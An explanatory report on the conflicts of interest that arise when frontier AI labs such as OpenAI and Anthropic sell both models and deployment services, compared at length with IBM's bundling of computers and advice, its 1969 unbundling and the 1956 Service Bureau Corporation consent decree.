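# Conflicts of Interest When Frontier AI Labs Sell Both Models and Deployment Services

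## What frontier labs sell besides models

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, or Google, which makes Gemini. Until recently these companies mostly sold access to a model, either by subscription or by the amount of text it processed, and customers worked out for themselves how to use it. Since May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic have also backed companies that help customers put the models to use. These companies send engineers into a client such as a bank or a hospital group, where they decide with its managers which tasks AI should take on, build a system around the lab's model, test it and keep it running. This work is called deployment services, and a services arm is a company or unit that a lab owns or backs to sell it.

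A business that buys AI needs someone to judge whether the system works. When a lab also sells deployment services, the people best placed to judge may work for the lab, which profits if they say the system works.

Forward deployed engineers do most of the work. They are employed by the supplier but build systems inside the customer's organisation. Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, traced the job to Palantir, a data-analysis company that until 2016 employed more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers. Orosz described the role as a mix of software, sales and platform engineering, though the sales part is easy to overlook.

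Frontier labs have two commercial reasons to sell deployment services. First, companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software (Fortune, 2026). Second, *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (Axios, July 2026) reports that frontier models have become so alike that labs struggle to win customers on performance alone.

### The labs' own services companies

OpenAI announced the OpenAI Deployment Company on 11 May 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), the lab owns most of the company and controls it, the company started with more than $4 billion, and its partners are 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (firms that connect a client's software from different suppliers). The private equity firm TPG leads the group, and the consultancies Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey are also investors. OpenAI described the company as a standalone business unit,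 but also wrote that it would "operate as an extension of OpenAI", with engineers who build for capabilities the lab has not yet released.

OpenAI's announcement omitted the financial terms. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* reports that investors valued the consulting arm at $10 billion before their investment, and that they get a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and a cap on their profits. An earlier article, The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo*, cited the Financial Times and reported that the 17.5% return applied each year for five years. It also reported that OpenAI would hold super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones, and would commit $500 million with an option to invest another $1 billion.

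Under the guarantee, if the company earns too little to pay investors 17.5% a year on their roughly $4 billion, OpenAI makes up the difference, which could cost it as much as $700 million a year. Because the investors' return is also capped, their stake resembles a high-interest loan more than a share, and OpenAI bears most of the gain or loss from the services business. OpenAI therefore has reason to want deployments to go ahead, both because it earns from the use of its models and because revenue from deployments reduces any shortfall it must cover.

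The partners bring customers as well as money. OpenAI wrote that its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and The Next Web called the companies owned by the private equity firms a captive channel for OpenAI's products. Some customers will therefore have an owner that also holds a stake in their adviser.

OpenAI's Deployment Company has grown by buying other firms. At the company's launch, OpenAI agreed to acquire Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. In July the Deployment Company agreed to acquire Northslope, a firm founded by Palantir alumni. Axios reported that the deal brought the company's engineering staff into the hundreds. Three months earlier, Google Cloud (2026) had listed Northslope among the specialist firms that would open practices for Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for AI in business.

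Anthropic announced its own venture on 4 May, a week before OpenAI, with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (Anthropic, 2026) names mid-sized companies as the target: community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems that could use AI but lack the staff to build and run it. Fortune put the committed capital at about $1.5 billion. The joint press release (Anthropic, 2026) lists the investors' network of hundreds of companies among the venture's advantages. The venture bought Fractional AI, an applied AI services firm, in May, and opened as Ode with Anthropic on 15 July, led by two of Fractional's founders.

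Hellman & Friedman (2026) presented Ode as a standalone company and gave no ownership shares. The remaining investors are Apollo, General Atlantic, GIC, Leonard Green and Sequoia Capital. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Ode had about 160 engineers and that its three lead partners were committing around $300 million each. If so, Anthropic supplied about a fifth of the money, though its share of the votes may differ. OpenAI plainly controls its deployment arm, while Anthropic's formal control of Ode looks weaker. The difference is smaller in daily work, because engineers from Anthropic and the old Fractional team together form Ode's core.

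Ode's founders call their approach "Claude-first", meaning that they use Anthropic's models where they can and rivals' models otherwise (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*). In August Ode bought another consultancy, its first acquisition since the launch (Hornstein, *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*).

Anthropic and Hg, a London private equity firm, plan a consultancy with offices in London and Berlin by the end of 2026, according to an October Financial Times report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*. Anthropic would pay its share from its own balance sheet, and the consultancy would work partly with businesses that Hg owns. Anthropic and Hg declined to comment.

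### Microsoft, Amazon and Google

The large cloud companies sell the computing power that models run on, so they have a similar reason to help customers deploy AI. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, set up its deployment unit on 30 June 2026. Amazon wrote that its engineers build inside the customer's own AWS account and aim to leave the customer able to manage on its own. Quartz (2026) reported that engagements run in cycles of about 45 days with five or six engineers each.

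Microsoft followed two days later with the Microsoft Frontier Company, which offers customers a choice of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft itself and open-source developers. Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the ‘Frontier Company’* that, despite its name, it is not a separate company and seems to be a makeover of existing consulting groups, perhaps partly funded with existing money. Foley also quoted Lane Shelton, an adviser to Microsoft's customers, on how the business makes money: "Free deployment is the customer acquisition cost and the consumption meters are the payback."

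Google provides deployment services mainly through other firms. Its engineers work alongside consultants at Accenture, Deloitte and others, and in September Accenture opened a group to install Gemini Enterprise at clients' offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *The AI industry's answer to weak returns is consultants*, counted the group as the fifth deployment unit of the year. It belongs to Accenture's much larger Google practice, which has nearly 50,000 people trained in Google's technology, according to CIO Dive.

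| Unit | Who stands behind it | Money | Engineers and other staff | What they build on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deployment Company | OpenAI, with majority and control | over $4 billion | hundreds | OpenAI's models | OpenAI, Axios |
| Ode with Anthropic | Anthropic and investment firms | about $1.5 billion | about 160 | Claude first, rivals' models as a fallback | Dina, Parekh |
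| Microsoft Frontier Company | Microsoft | $2.5 billion | 6,000 | Microsoft's platform, several makers' models | Microsoft |
| AWS Forward Deployed Engineering | Amazon | $1 billion | thousands | the customer's AWS account | Amazon, Quartz |
| Accenture's Gemini Enterprise group | Accenture, with Google Cloud | share of Google's partner money unknown | up to 1,000 | Gemini Enterprise | Stanciuc |

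### The route through consultancies

A customer can also get a lab's model from a consultancy in the lab's partner network. The lab trains and certifies the consultants and often helps pay for the early work. The consultancy sells and runs the project, and the lab earns money when the customer uses the model. Anthropic wrote that such firms, including Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, lead this work for the world's largest enterprises. Ode is also joining Anthropic's network.

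Google Cloud's $750 million fund for partners, announced in April, pays for trial projects and "usage incentives", and Accenture, BCG, Deloitte and McKinsey get early access to new Gemini models. In *Google Cloud’s $750M Partner Bet* (Haranas, 2026), Google director Samrah Khan says some of the funding is for partners that "have made a bet on Google's AI platform".

IBM took the same route with OpenAI. Greiner (2026), in *IBM partners with OpenAI to drive enterprise AI deployment*, reported that in August 2026 IBM agreed to build OpenAI's models into the platform its consultants use, join the OpenAI Partner Network and certify thousands of consultants and engineers through it. Some big consulting firms work with several AI suppliers, although Mark Tauschek, an analyst whom Greiner quoted, thought they were "all picking their horses". Accenture appears on the partner lists of Anthropic, Google,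 Microsoft and OpenAI, and OpenAI is putting $150 million into its partner network. IBM's *OpenAI consulting services* (2026) features a project for the travel company trivago that used several AI providers. A consultancy with ties to four suppliers has less reason to favour any one of them, though it still gains when a client buys AI. IBM also sells AI governance and risk management on the same page as deployment, so one firm can offer both to install a system and to oversee its risks.

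### One deployment, step by step

Anthropic used a group of physician practices to illustrate its venture, and OpenAI described the usual order of work. Together, with some gaps filled in, the two accounts suggest what a single job looks like. It might take months or years, with one to five engineers on site. Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's in-house programme, gave those ranges in a Wall Street Journal report, according to 赵's Chinese summary of the report, *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*.

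At a clinic, the job starts with a small team from the services arm asking doctors and IT staff how they spend their day. Part of it goes on writing up visits, medical coding (turning a visit into billing codes), prior authorisations (an insurer's approval before treatment) and compliance reviews. The engineers use what the clinicians tell them to judge where AI would help, and whether it would help at all. The clinic gains from an accurate answer, even if the answer is to redesign a form and buy nothing, whereas the services arm gains from an answer that leads to a project.

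Managers and engineers then pick a few tasks to begin with. The managers make the final decision, but they choose from a list that the engineers helped write. An assistant that drafts a note after every visit brings the lab far more usage fees than a tool that checks compliance files once a quarter. If the compliance tool would save the clinic more trouble, the clinic's interests conflict with the lab's.

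The model may be chosen before the job starts. OpenAI wrote only of connecting its own models. Ode's engineers, some of whom are from Anthropic, can use a rival's model when they decide Claude is inadequate. The lab earns money from every note its model drafts for as long as the system runs, but the clinic would benefit from the cheapest tool that does the job, which could be a rival's model or ordinary software without AI. Microsoft offers several makers' models and earns money as long as the work stays on its platform, so its engineers have less reason to favor one model but a strong reason to promote Microsoft's cloud.

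Building a clinic's system involves dozens of small decisions, such as which patient records it can read, which actions need a doctor's approval, and how closely to fit it to one model. The supplier's engineers make nearly all of them, and few clinics employ anyone who could challenge their choices. Fitting the system closely to one model tends to improve results, but it also makes switching suppliers harder, which benefits the current supplier. OpenAI advertises its engineers' knowledge of its coming models as an advantage. It probably is, but the systems they design around those models will work less well with a competitor's.

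Testing involves judging whether the system is good enough. That depends on which cases go into the test, what counts as an error and where the pass mark is set. For example, a note that leaves out a drug allergy and a note with a clumsy sentence could each count as one mistake. Here the builders, who gain from a pass, make these choices when they write the test with help from the clinic's staff.

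Staff at the Spanish bank BBVA had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer showed them another way to build it, which included AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that check the output of other agents. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to the bank's risk staff, as summarised by 赵. The improvement looks real, but OpenAI supplied the method of checking, and BBVA, which vouches for the result, is also a founding partner of the OpenAI Deployment Company.

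Amazon charges fixed prices for outcomes instead of billing by the hour, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). This gives Amazon a reason to finish the job, but also a financial stake in whether the outcome is judged to have been achieved.

The customer decides, at least formally, whether a system goes live. The manager who championed the project benefits if the answer is yes, and so does the supplier, which gets no usage until launch. A pilot lets a customer find out at low cost that a system fails, but Foley noted that one of Microsoft's tag lines for its new unit was "No Pilots. Scale from Day One."

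Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use. Someone has to judge whether the system still works after the lab changes the model and, when a note is wrong, whether the model, the clinic's data or the doctor caused the error. Anthropic promised support "over the long term", so the people who built the system may well make these judgments. They benefit if the data is at fault, while the clinic needs to know the true cause, especially if it is a reason to switch.

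### Conflicts of interest, bundles and ties

Someone has a conflict of interest when others trust them to judge on their behalf and they gain from one answer, whether or not the gain distorts their judgement. The engineer at the clinic has one at almost every step and may still give excellent advice. A conflict is a reason to want the person's judgement checked, but it doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong.

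An independent assessment would serve as a check. It is a judgement of how a deployed system performs, made by someone who gains nothing from the result and can publish it or act on it. A clinic's own quality staff can act on what they find, but they may answer to the manager who bought the system. An outside expert under a strict confidentiality agreement may be neutral but unable to tell anyone. When the company that built or sold a system tests it, it is doing a self-evaluation, which can be careful and honest but is not independent.

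Labs let outside assessors in for some purposes. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment (whether they behave as their makers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring systems, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest and publication. Besides the model, a clinic's note-writing system depends on the clinic's records, its settings and its doctors' habits, which an assessor at OpenAI's offices does not see.

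In competition policy, bundling means selling several things together at one price, and tying means selling one thing only to buyers who also take another. Suppose a lab's separate prices for the clinic group are $500,000 a year for its model and $300,000 for engineers. Offering both for $650,000 is bundling, and the clinic group can still buy the model alone and hire engineers elsewhere. Sending engineers only to clinics that run the lab's model is tying, even if the lab prices the two separately.

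By these definitions, Shelton's account of Microsoft describes a bundle, because the price of later usage includes the cost of the free engineering. Ode's approach is not a strict tie as long as its engineers do install rivals' models. OpenAI mentioned only its own models and announced no condition of sale. Harm to competition and harm to assessment are separate questions, but they can be connected. A customer that pays separately for advice could spend that money on an outsider instead, whereas an outsider competing with free engineering has to persuade the customer to pay for something it already seems to have.

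Whether selling models and deployment services together reduces independent assessment depends on what advice customers would otherwise get. Buying advice from a separate company does not guarantee independence, because that company is often a consultancy that the lab trains and partly funds. The mid-sized businesses that Ode wants as customers might otherwise hire no adviser and run no serious tests. A lab's services arm could displace an independent check at a large bank with its own specialists, but it may give a small clinic group more testing than it would otherwise have had.

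## How IBM bundled machines, software and advice, and what changed in 1969

In the 1950s and 1960s IBM sold computers much as AI labs' services arms now sell AI. Its engineers worked inside customers' organisations, helped managers decide what a computer should do, and wrote many of the programs. The price of the machine covered all of this. In June 1969 IBM announced that it would charge separately for much of this help. Comparing the years before and after the announcement is one way to test whether a single price makes a system harder to judge. The test is imperfect, because a recession began within months and computers were getting cheaper throughout the period.

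IBM was by far the largest supplier of mainframes, the large central computers that businesses and governments used for jobs such as billing and payroll. In *IBM*, a 1974 article in Reason, the computer scientist Sara Baase put its market share at roughly 70% and noted that it had been as high as 90%.

### One price for the machine and the help

Burton Grad, who joined IBM in 1960 and later helped plan the 1969 change, described IBM's bundle in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Burton Grad (IBM)* (2007). The hardware price covered programs, training courses and the time of systems engineers, IBM employees who helped customers decide whether to get a computer and what to do with it. Univac, Burroughs and RCA sold their computers the same way, so customers could not avoid the bundle by switching manufacturers.

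IBM's systems engineers had a conflict of interest much like that of an AI lab's engineer at a clinic. *Historical Narrative*, a statement by the economists Mancke, Fisher and McKie (1980) that IBM used in its defence against a government antitrust suit, described the engineers as helping the IBM salesman as well as the customer. An engineer who told a factory that it did not need a computer would have undone the salesman's work.

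Hugh Williams, a senior technical adviser at IBM, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985) that before 1969 IBM's systems engineers also did most of the programming, working with customers, with plenty of staff on both sides. Two of IBM's most valuable programs came out of this kind of joint work. IBM and the electricity company Commonwealth Edison built CICS, which lets many people at separate terminals use one computer at the same time. IBM and the aerospace company Rockwell built IMS, which stores and retrieves large collections of records. Customers' programmers who had helped write a program presumably knew a good deal about its faults, which gave them some check on IBM's work.

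IBM also kept a catalogue of programs that any customer could have for free. Its divisions had written some, and its branch offices had written others for a single client. Customers also contributed programs, which IBM passed on as they were. Williams said programmers liked to see their work used, but many regretted it when strangers called them at home about a program that didn't work.

IBM's managers judged software largely by the machines it helped sell. Arch McGill, who ran IBM's marketing to particular industries, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Arch McGill* (1985) that his staff estimated how much hardware a program would sell and used the figure to justify the program's budget. A program that saved a customer money without requiring a bigger computer would have been hard to justify.

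### What the customer could not see

The bill did not show what the help cost. Grad estimated that building a machine cost IBM 5% to 10% of the price it charged, while marketing, including systems engineers and repair engineers, cost about 20%, but customers saw neither figure. Baase wrote that buyers often paid for services they didn't want, or could have bought more cheaply elsewhere, because they wanted the IBM machine enough to accept the package.

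Customers who paid IBM the same price did not get the same help. Larry Schoenberg, who founded the programming company AGS Computers, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lawrence J. Schoenberg* (1985) that free programming went to important accounts, to customers whose projects interested IBM, and to "the guy who squawked the loudest". Because IBM did not price the work separately, quieter customers could not easily find out that they were getting less. Grad recalled that IBM's lawyers advised Thomas Watson Jr., the company's chairman, that customers who had got less could sue for the service they had already paid for.

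The quality of the programs was just as hard to judge. In 1985, Grad recalled a standing joke at IBM that, for small machines such as the 1620, a long list of programs mattered more than whether any of them ran properly. IBM used the list to persuade buyers that a computer could do many things. Customers had not paid for the programs, so they could not ask for refunds.

IBM did not know how much free programming its systems engineers did for customers. Before it set a price for their work, it asked them how they spent their time, and they reported almost no programming. The planners used a figure of under 5%. In one interview, McGill put the true share at 50% and Grad agreed that it was at least that, though in 2007 Grad gave 20% to 30%. Even 20% is more than four times the planners' figure. An outsider would have found it even harder to judge what the engineers' advice was worth.

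### The case for the bundle

IBM defended bundling by arguing that customers wanted it and had good reason to. Mancke, Fisher and McKie set out this defence at length, drawing much of it from people who had worked for IBM's rivals.

IBM's bundled services began with customers who knew little about computers. A research manager at General Motors testified that in 1952 perhaps three or four small groups at the company knew anything about computers beyond what was in the newspapers. When he gave talks to its engineers, some thought computers were a passing fad. Trained people were also scarce. John Mauchly, who helped design the UNIVAC computer, wrote in the mid-1950s that some of his own company's industrial installations might have gone quite differently if more trained people had been available.

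Customers in that position asked for what Richard Bloch, who had run Raytheon's computer division, called "total competence". They wanted the machine, its attached equipment, the software and programming help from one company, since they were taking a large risk and couldn't get the other parts elsewhere. A single supplier was also responsible for the whole system. If the payroll failed to run, few customers who had bought from four companies could have worked out which one was at fault.

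Manufacturers that offered less than IBM had to change. Control Data Corporation, which later sued IBM, at first sold its 1604 computer with little software to customers who could write their own. Its head, William Norris, testified that the company could not sell to a wider market until it also supplied the programs. UNIVAC's makers at first refused to lease their machines, but gave in to pressure from customers.

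Leasing is the part of the defence that bears most directly on assessment. Because IBM and others rented out computers on short terms, a customer who was unhappy with the computer or the service could demand that the supplier remove the machine at once, and the supplier would bear much of the loss. One former IBM systems engineer said that IBM had to educate customers "not only to place it on lease, but to keep on lease". On this view, a customer did not need to judge a computer well in advance, because it could try one and send it back.

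The training may also have left customers better able to judge for themselves. Bernie Goldstein, who ran computer services companies in the 1960s, compared IBM with Univac at the *ADAPSO Reunion Workshop* (2002), held for people from the software and services trade association. He said that when a Univac customer had trouble with a program, Univac sent experts to fix it. IBM spent the same money on schools that taught customers to fix such problems themselves, although the training was in how to use IBM's machines.

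This defence is convincing for the early 1950s but less so for each year after. Ralph Pfeiffer of IBM testified that customers in 1956 needed support in a way they no longer did, and the engineer who described the trauma of a first computer added that the second or third was much easier. The defence also justifies offering everything together, but not making customers who wanted only the machine pay for the rest. IBM already charged separately for services when it competed for US government work, so separate prices were practical. The right to return a machine protects only customers who can tell that the machine or the advice is bad.

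### The announcement of June 1969

IBM's lawyers had warned that a company judged to be a monopoly could not legally tie one product to another, as the former IBM manager Watts Humphrey recalled in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10*. In December 1968 Watson set up a task force of more than 100 people to price as much of the bundle separately as it could. Grad, Williams and a third manager, Ted Climis, handled the software. They had to show that each program would make a profit by itself, which meant forecasting demand for programs that nobody had ever paid for. When they forecast that CICS would sell more than 100 copies, the marketing staff laughed and would support a forecast of only about 40. Partly for that reason, IBM priced the program low, and it went on to sell about 15,000 copies.

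IBM announced the changes on 23 June 1969 and put them into effect on 1 January 1970. It would now charge for systems engineers' time, training, large programming projects and 17 programs, including CICS and IMS. Grad and Williams also remembered prices for most programming languages and for utilities such as sorting programs. Customers who already had a program could keep it at no charge, and IBM honoured earlier promises of support for a limited time. In Europe it charged for software from the start but delayed charging for services by about a year, which gave it a chance to learn from its mistakes in the United States.

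In return IBM cut the price of its hardware by 3%. Luanne Johnson, a software executive who read about 150 press articles from the time, told McGill that writers had expected the software and services to be worth 10% to 15% of the price. One commentator complained that IBM had only reversed a 3% increase from a few months before. A Barron's article headlined "Unbundle of Joy" argued that IBM, while seeming to act under legal pressure, had created new markets that it could easily dominate. Williams replied in 1985 that he wished this had been true, because IBM lost heavily in some of those markets.

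A rough calculation shows why customers were angry. A company that paid $500,000 a year to rent IBM machines would have saved $15,000 from the 3% cut. Schoenberg's company charged an average of $96 a day for a programmer in 1968, so the saving would have paid for about 156 days of work, well under a year of one person's time. A cut of 10% to 15% would have paid for two or three people. Customers who had never used IBM's engineers saved a little money, while those who relied on them paid much more than before.

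The operating systems, which control a computer's basic functions and run its other programs, stayed free. So did several related programs, including a simple programming language, the assembler. IBM called these System Control Programming and justified the exception by arguing that customers could not run the machine without them. The product divisions, which wrote the operating systems, also argued that engineers choose whether to put a function in hardware or software, and that pricing one separately would distort that choice.

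That second argument is somewhat convincing, but the line IBM drew between free and priced software was harder to defend. Lawyers compared the operating system to the tyres on a new car, or to its petrol, and Williams pointed out that drivers pay for petrol. Grad said IBM expected to lose if a strong lawsuit challenged the line, since "there was no underlying theoretic argument that would back up the position". Whether IBM charged for a program often depended on who had written it. CICS works like a small operating system inside the main one, so IBM could have kept it free. IBM charged for it because the division that dealt with customers had built it, after the product divisions had declined to.

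The exception also had an effect IBM had not wanted. A customer could get the operating system free with one IBM machine and use it on the next five, whoever supplied them. Grad thought this created an opening for companies that leased out IBM machines and for makers of compatible ones. IBM did not charge for operating systems until the late 1970s.

IBM's offer remained hard to understand after it introduced separate prices. IBM sorted programs into three grades of support. Its repair engineers fixed Class A programs at the customer's site, its marketing division looked after Class B, and Class C had no support. Williams called the arguments behind the grades unintelligible and assumed that customers found them so too.

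### What followed, product by product

Rivals did best in databases. IBM charged for its database system, IMS, and Cincom, Software AG and the suppliers of IDMS all built successful businesses competing with it. IBM's operating systems stayed free for most of the 1970s, and no major company competed with them on IBM's mainframes. Taken alone, these two cases suggest that a separate price lets competitors in.

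CICS was an exception to this pattern. IBM charged for it from the same day as IMS, yet Grad told the Computer History Museum that by 1985 no competitor had become established against it. He could think of no technical reason. Lee Keet, who had sold a rival program called Task/Master, offered an explanation at the 2002 workshop. He said his company held more than 20% of the market until 1978, when IBM made CICS the control program for its database on smaller systems. Customers who wanted the database then had good reason to take CICS as well. According to Keet, IBM's representatives agreed that IBM was tying the two products and offered him some contract programming work. He decided not to sue. Neither man is neutral, since Grad had managed CICS and Keet had lost sales to it, but Keet's account at least explains why the market changed when it did.

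The market for operating systems did not become competitive even after IBM began to charge for them. Williams called them "marvelous moneymaking machines" and said there was no open market in them. IBM also had few competitors in programming languages at first, although it charged for most of its own.

Williams's explanation covers most of these cases. IBM's salesmen wrote the first proposal to a new customer, which normally included the machine, the operating system, a language, CICS and IMS. Rivals competed for later purchases. Suppliers of IDMS usually won a customer once it owned several computers and had become, in Williams's phrase, "reasonably independent". So separate pricing mattered less than who was working with the customer when it first decided what to buy. A lab's services arm is present at that point, often before the customer has any AI staff of its own.

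IBM's repair business became a separate division and made money, but its custom programming had little success because competitors took much of the work. The application programs that IBM had written for insurers also had little success.

People who were there disagree about how far unbundling created the independent software industry. Grad believed that it did, because customers would not pay for programs while IBM gave its own away. Schoenberg thought that the easy stock-market money of 1967 and 1968 had started more companies than IBM's announcement, and that falling hardware prices mattered most. The history of Applied Data Research offers some support for both views. It was selling a program called Autoflow by 1965, four years before the change, but its co-founder Martin Goetz spent those years competing with IBM's free software.

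The wider industry took much longer to change. According to *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* (Baldwin, 2017), companies that made whole systems themselves still dominated in 1980, and the shift to separate suppliers of chips, computers and software came between 1985 and 1995. IBM partly returned to bundling in the early 1980s, when it sold 14 programs, including an operating system, as one package for small customers. After Goetz's company complained, IBM let customers leave out a program and pay less.

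This evidence is about competition and bears on assessment only indirectly. A customer who can choose between two databases has a reason to compare them, and each seller is eager to point out the other's faults.

### What customers lost when advice had a price

Customers complained loudest about the new charges for systems engineers. Grad recalled at the Computer History Museum workshop that every customer was unhappy about them, and IBM changed its rules in response. Customers had grown used to having an experienced person on hand, and many now had to justify the expense for the first time. In particular, they refused to pay IBM's rates for simple programming, which IBM's planners hadn't known customers were getting. Grad called the result "a disaster" for IBM. IBM also learned which parts of the help customers valued enough to buy, which bundling had hidden.

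Grad thought the change helped independent programming companies grow, but Schoenberg remembered mostly fear. His colleagues thought IBM would compete for their customers now that it was paid for programming. IBM did set up a group to sell custom programming, but it had little success. Schoenberg also played down the loss to customers as a whole, since many had never received free programming from IBM.

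Schoenberg was more worried about training. Companies learned in the middle of their budget year that they would have to pay for courses, and by his account they stopped sending people. Until then, banks and insurance companies had hired newcomers and paid for them to become programmers. Now they retrained their own clerks with IBM's help, and some avoided choosing their best staff because those were the most likely to leave. The recession cut budgets further. Grad questioned part of this account because he believed that most large companies had their own training programmes, and there are no figures to settle the question. If Schoenberg was right, unbundling left customers with fewer employees who could judge an IBM system, at least for a few years.

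Smaller customers found other advisers. By the time IBM was selling its System/32, 34 and 36 small business computers, its salesmen would often sell a machine and then send the buyer to a local reseller. The reseller had a program for the buyer's trade, which it installed, adapted and taught people to use. Williams thought the arrangement suited both the salesman and the customer. The reseller did not work for IBM, but it had a package to sell and got some of its customers from IBM's salesmen, much as a consultancy in a lab's partner network does today.

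### Who judged computers before and after 1969

Well before the unbundling, large organisations with their own experts evaluated computers themselves, though few businesses had comparable staff. Mancke, Fisher and McKie described two such organisations. From 1959 to 1963 John Jones was in charge of evaluating and choosing computers at the Air Force Logistics Command, which had a data-processing budget of $26 million. Managers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which had one of the country's most sophisticated installations, worked out early on that buying a machine cost less over five years than leasing it.

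The US government also tested some machines before it accepted them. *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971 part 2* (1980), which continues the economists' narrative, covers the Model 90, a very fast computer that IBM developed in the 1960s for customers such as nuclear laboratories and the National Security Agency. Every Model 90 that the government tested passed.

IBM's own checks had gone less smoothly. Its Product Test unit withheld its support when the company announced the machine in 1964, because there was nothing yet to test in the normal way. One manager explained that IBM had to tell customers about the machine early because it needed to work out the design with them. Senior managers went ahead on the judgement of their best engineers, and a fault in the circuits then delayed the first delivery by nine months. They may well have been right to go ahead, since the machines did work. But they could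 overrule IBM's own test unit, unlike a government agency that was free to turn the machine down.

Outsiders compared computers too. In December 1965 Frederic Withington, who later testified in the government's antitrust case, reviewed System/360, IBM's main family of machines. He wrote that the Model 30 had at first performed worse for its price than some competitors, and that IBM had then given it a faster memory at no extra charge. Customers could also buy SCERT, a program that estimated how a planned system would perform. Schoenberg thought it existed by 1963 and Grad dated it to 1965 or 1966, both before the unbundling.

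Most of these checks were in use before 1969, so separate prices did not create them. This does not show how many ordinary customers used any of them.

By 1973 most managers said they could judge for themselves. The magazine Datamation asked 400 data-processing managers whether people waited for IBM's approval before buying new technology. Baase reported in Reason that 83% said no, because they trusted their own staff. Datamation's editor was sceptical, and managers are hardly neutral judges of their own departments. But the same managers ranked IBM highest for service and reliability and lowest for performance per dollar, so they at least judged IBM's service separately from its value for money.

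IBM's staff made one of the most detailed assessments of the company's computers, comparing System/360 with competitors' machines and rating several of its own models inferior. Outsiders learned of this only in 1973, when Telex, a maker of attachments for IBM computers, took IBM to court and some 40,000 pages of internal documents entered the record. Baase thought that competitors had no more right to read these documents than to read anyone's private papers. The ratings would have been very useful some years earlier to a customer who had chosen one of those models on IBM's advice. Baase did not say whether the systems engineers who gave the advice had seen the ratings.

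Rivals sometimes checked IBM's claims. IBM once advertised a new sorting program as much faster than before, and Syncsort, which sold a competing program, showed that IBM's test cases were wrong. IBM withdrew the claim. Grad, who told the story, placed it in the mid-1980s or later. Syncsort was not independent, since it stood to gain from the result, but it had the skill and motive to repeat the test. Its business would have been harder to build if IBM had kept giving away its own sorting program.

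These checks applied to machines, packaged programs or a supplier's general reputation, but none covered a program that a systems engineer had written for one insurance company using its records and procedures. Only people inside the company could test such a program, both before and after 1969, and if Schoenberg was right, insurers were by then training fewer of them.

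## IBM's separate service company and the antitrust suit

IBM introduced separate prices by choice in 1969, but the US government had been trying to change how the company sold services since the 1950s. In 1956 the government got IBM to move one service business into a separate company, and in 1969 it sued to break up IBM itself. In both cases it sought structural remedies, which change who owns or does what, rather than conduct remedies, which set rules for a company's behavior without changing its structure. Both cases were about competition, not the quality of IBM's advice.

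### The settlement of 1956

A service bureau did computing for customers that had no machine of their own. A wholesaler could send in its time sheets, and the bureau would process them and return the payroll for a fee. IBM ran service bureaus alongside its main business of leasing machines.

In January 1952 the Justice Department sued IBM for monopolising the market for tabulating machines, which sorted and added up data stored as holes in cards. The department's *United States Memorandum in Support of Judgment Termination* (1996) lists the main complaints: IBM leased its machines and refused to sell them, charged a single price for rental and repair, and restricted customers from experimenting with the machines or attaching other equipment. By 1955 IBM was leasing computers in the same way. Government lawyers told the court that a settlement that excluded computers would be obsolete before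 it took effect, according to the department's *U.S. Preliminary Statement of Issues* (1995).

In June 1955 the government asked for IBM to sell its service bureaus. The Justice Department's *United States' Memorandum in Support of Partial Termination* (1995) gives two reasons. IBM owned the only significant service bureau company and could use it to introduce its machines to new customers. It could also subsidise the bureaus from its machine business, which independent bureaus could not do.

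IBM and the government settled for a service subsidiary that IBM could own outright. Judge David Edelstein entered the settlement on 25 January 1956 as a consent decree, which made it legally binding. He heard no testimony and IBM admitted nothing, so the decree is not evidence that IBM's bureaus had served customers badly.

### The rules for the Service Bureau Corporation

Section VIII of the 1956 decree in *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* gave IBM a year to transfer all its service bureau contracts to a new company, the Service Bureau Corporation, and barred IBM from running that business itself. The Trade Regulation Reporter prints the decree in full.

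Several rules kept the two companies apart. The new company could not use IBM's name. A similar rule today would bar lab-backed services arms from using their current names. The company also could not employ anyone who worked for IBM or took orders for IBM machines. For the first five years, the court had to approve a majority of its directors. After three years, it could rent space from IBM at no more than a fifth of its locations.

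The company also had to keep separate accounts, which independent accountants audited every year, and charge prices that covered its costs. If a payroll job cost it $1,000 in machine rent, wages and office space, it had to charge about $1,000, although it could go lower to match a competitor's price. Without this rule, IBM could have let it charge $700 and made up the other $300 from machine rentals.

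IBM also had to supply machines to its subsidiary on the same terms and with the same delivery times as to any rival bureau. It had to promptly tell bureaus that used IBM machines about new models and sell them the same manuals it gave the subsidiary.

These rules suited the government's purpose of putting independent bureaus on an equal footing with IBM's. The ban on taking orders for machines came closest to dealing with biased advice, because an employee of the Service Bureau Corporation did not lose a sale by telling a customer that it did not need its own computer. But IBM still owned the company and would have liked to lease the customer a machine.

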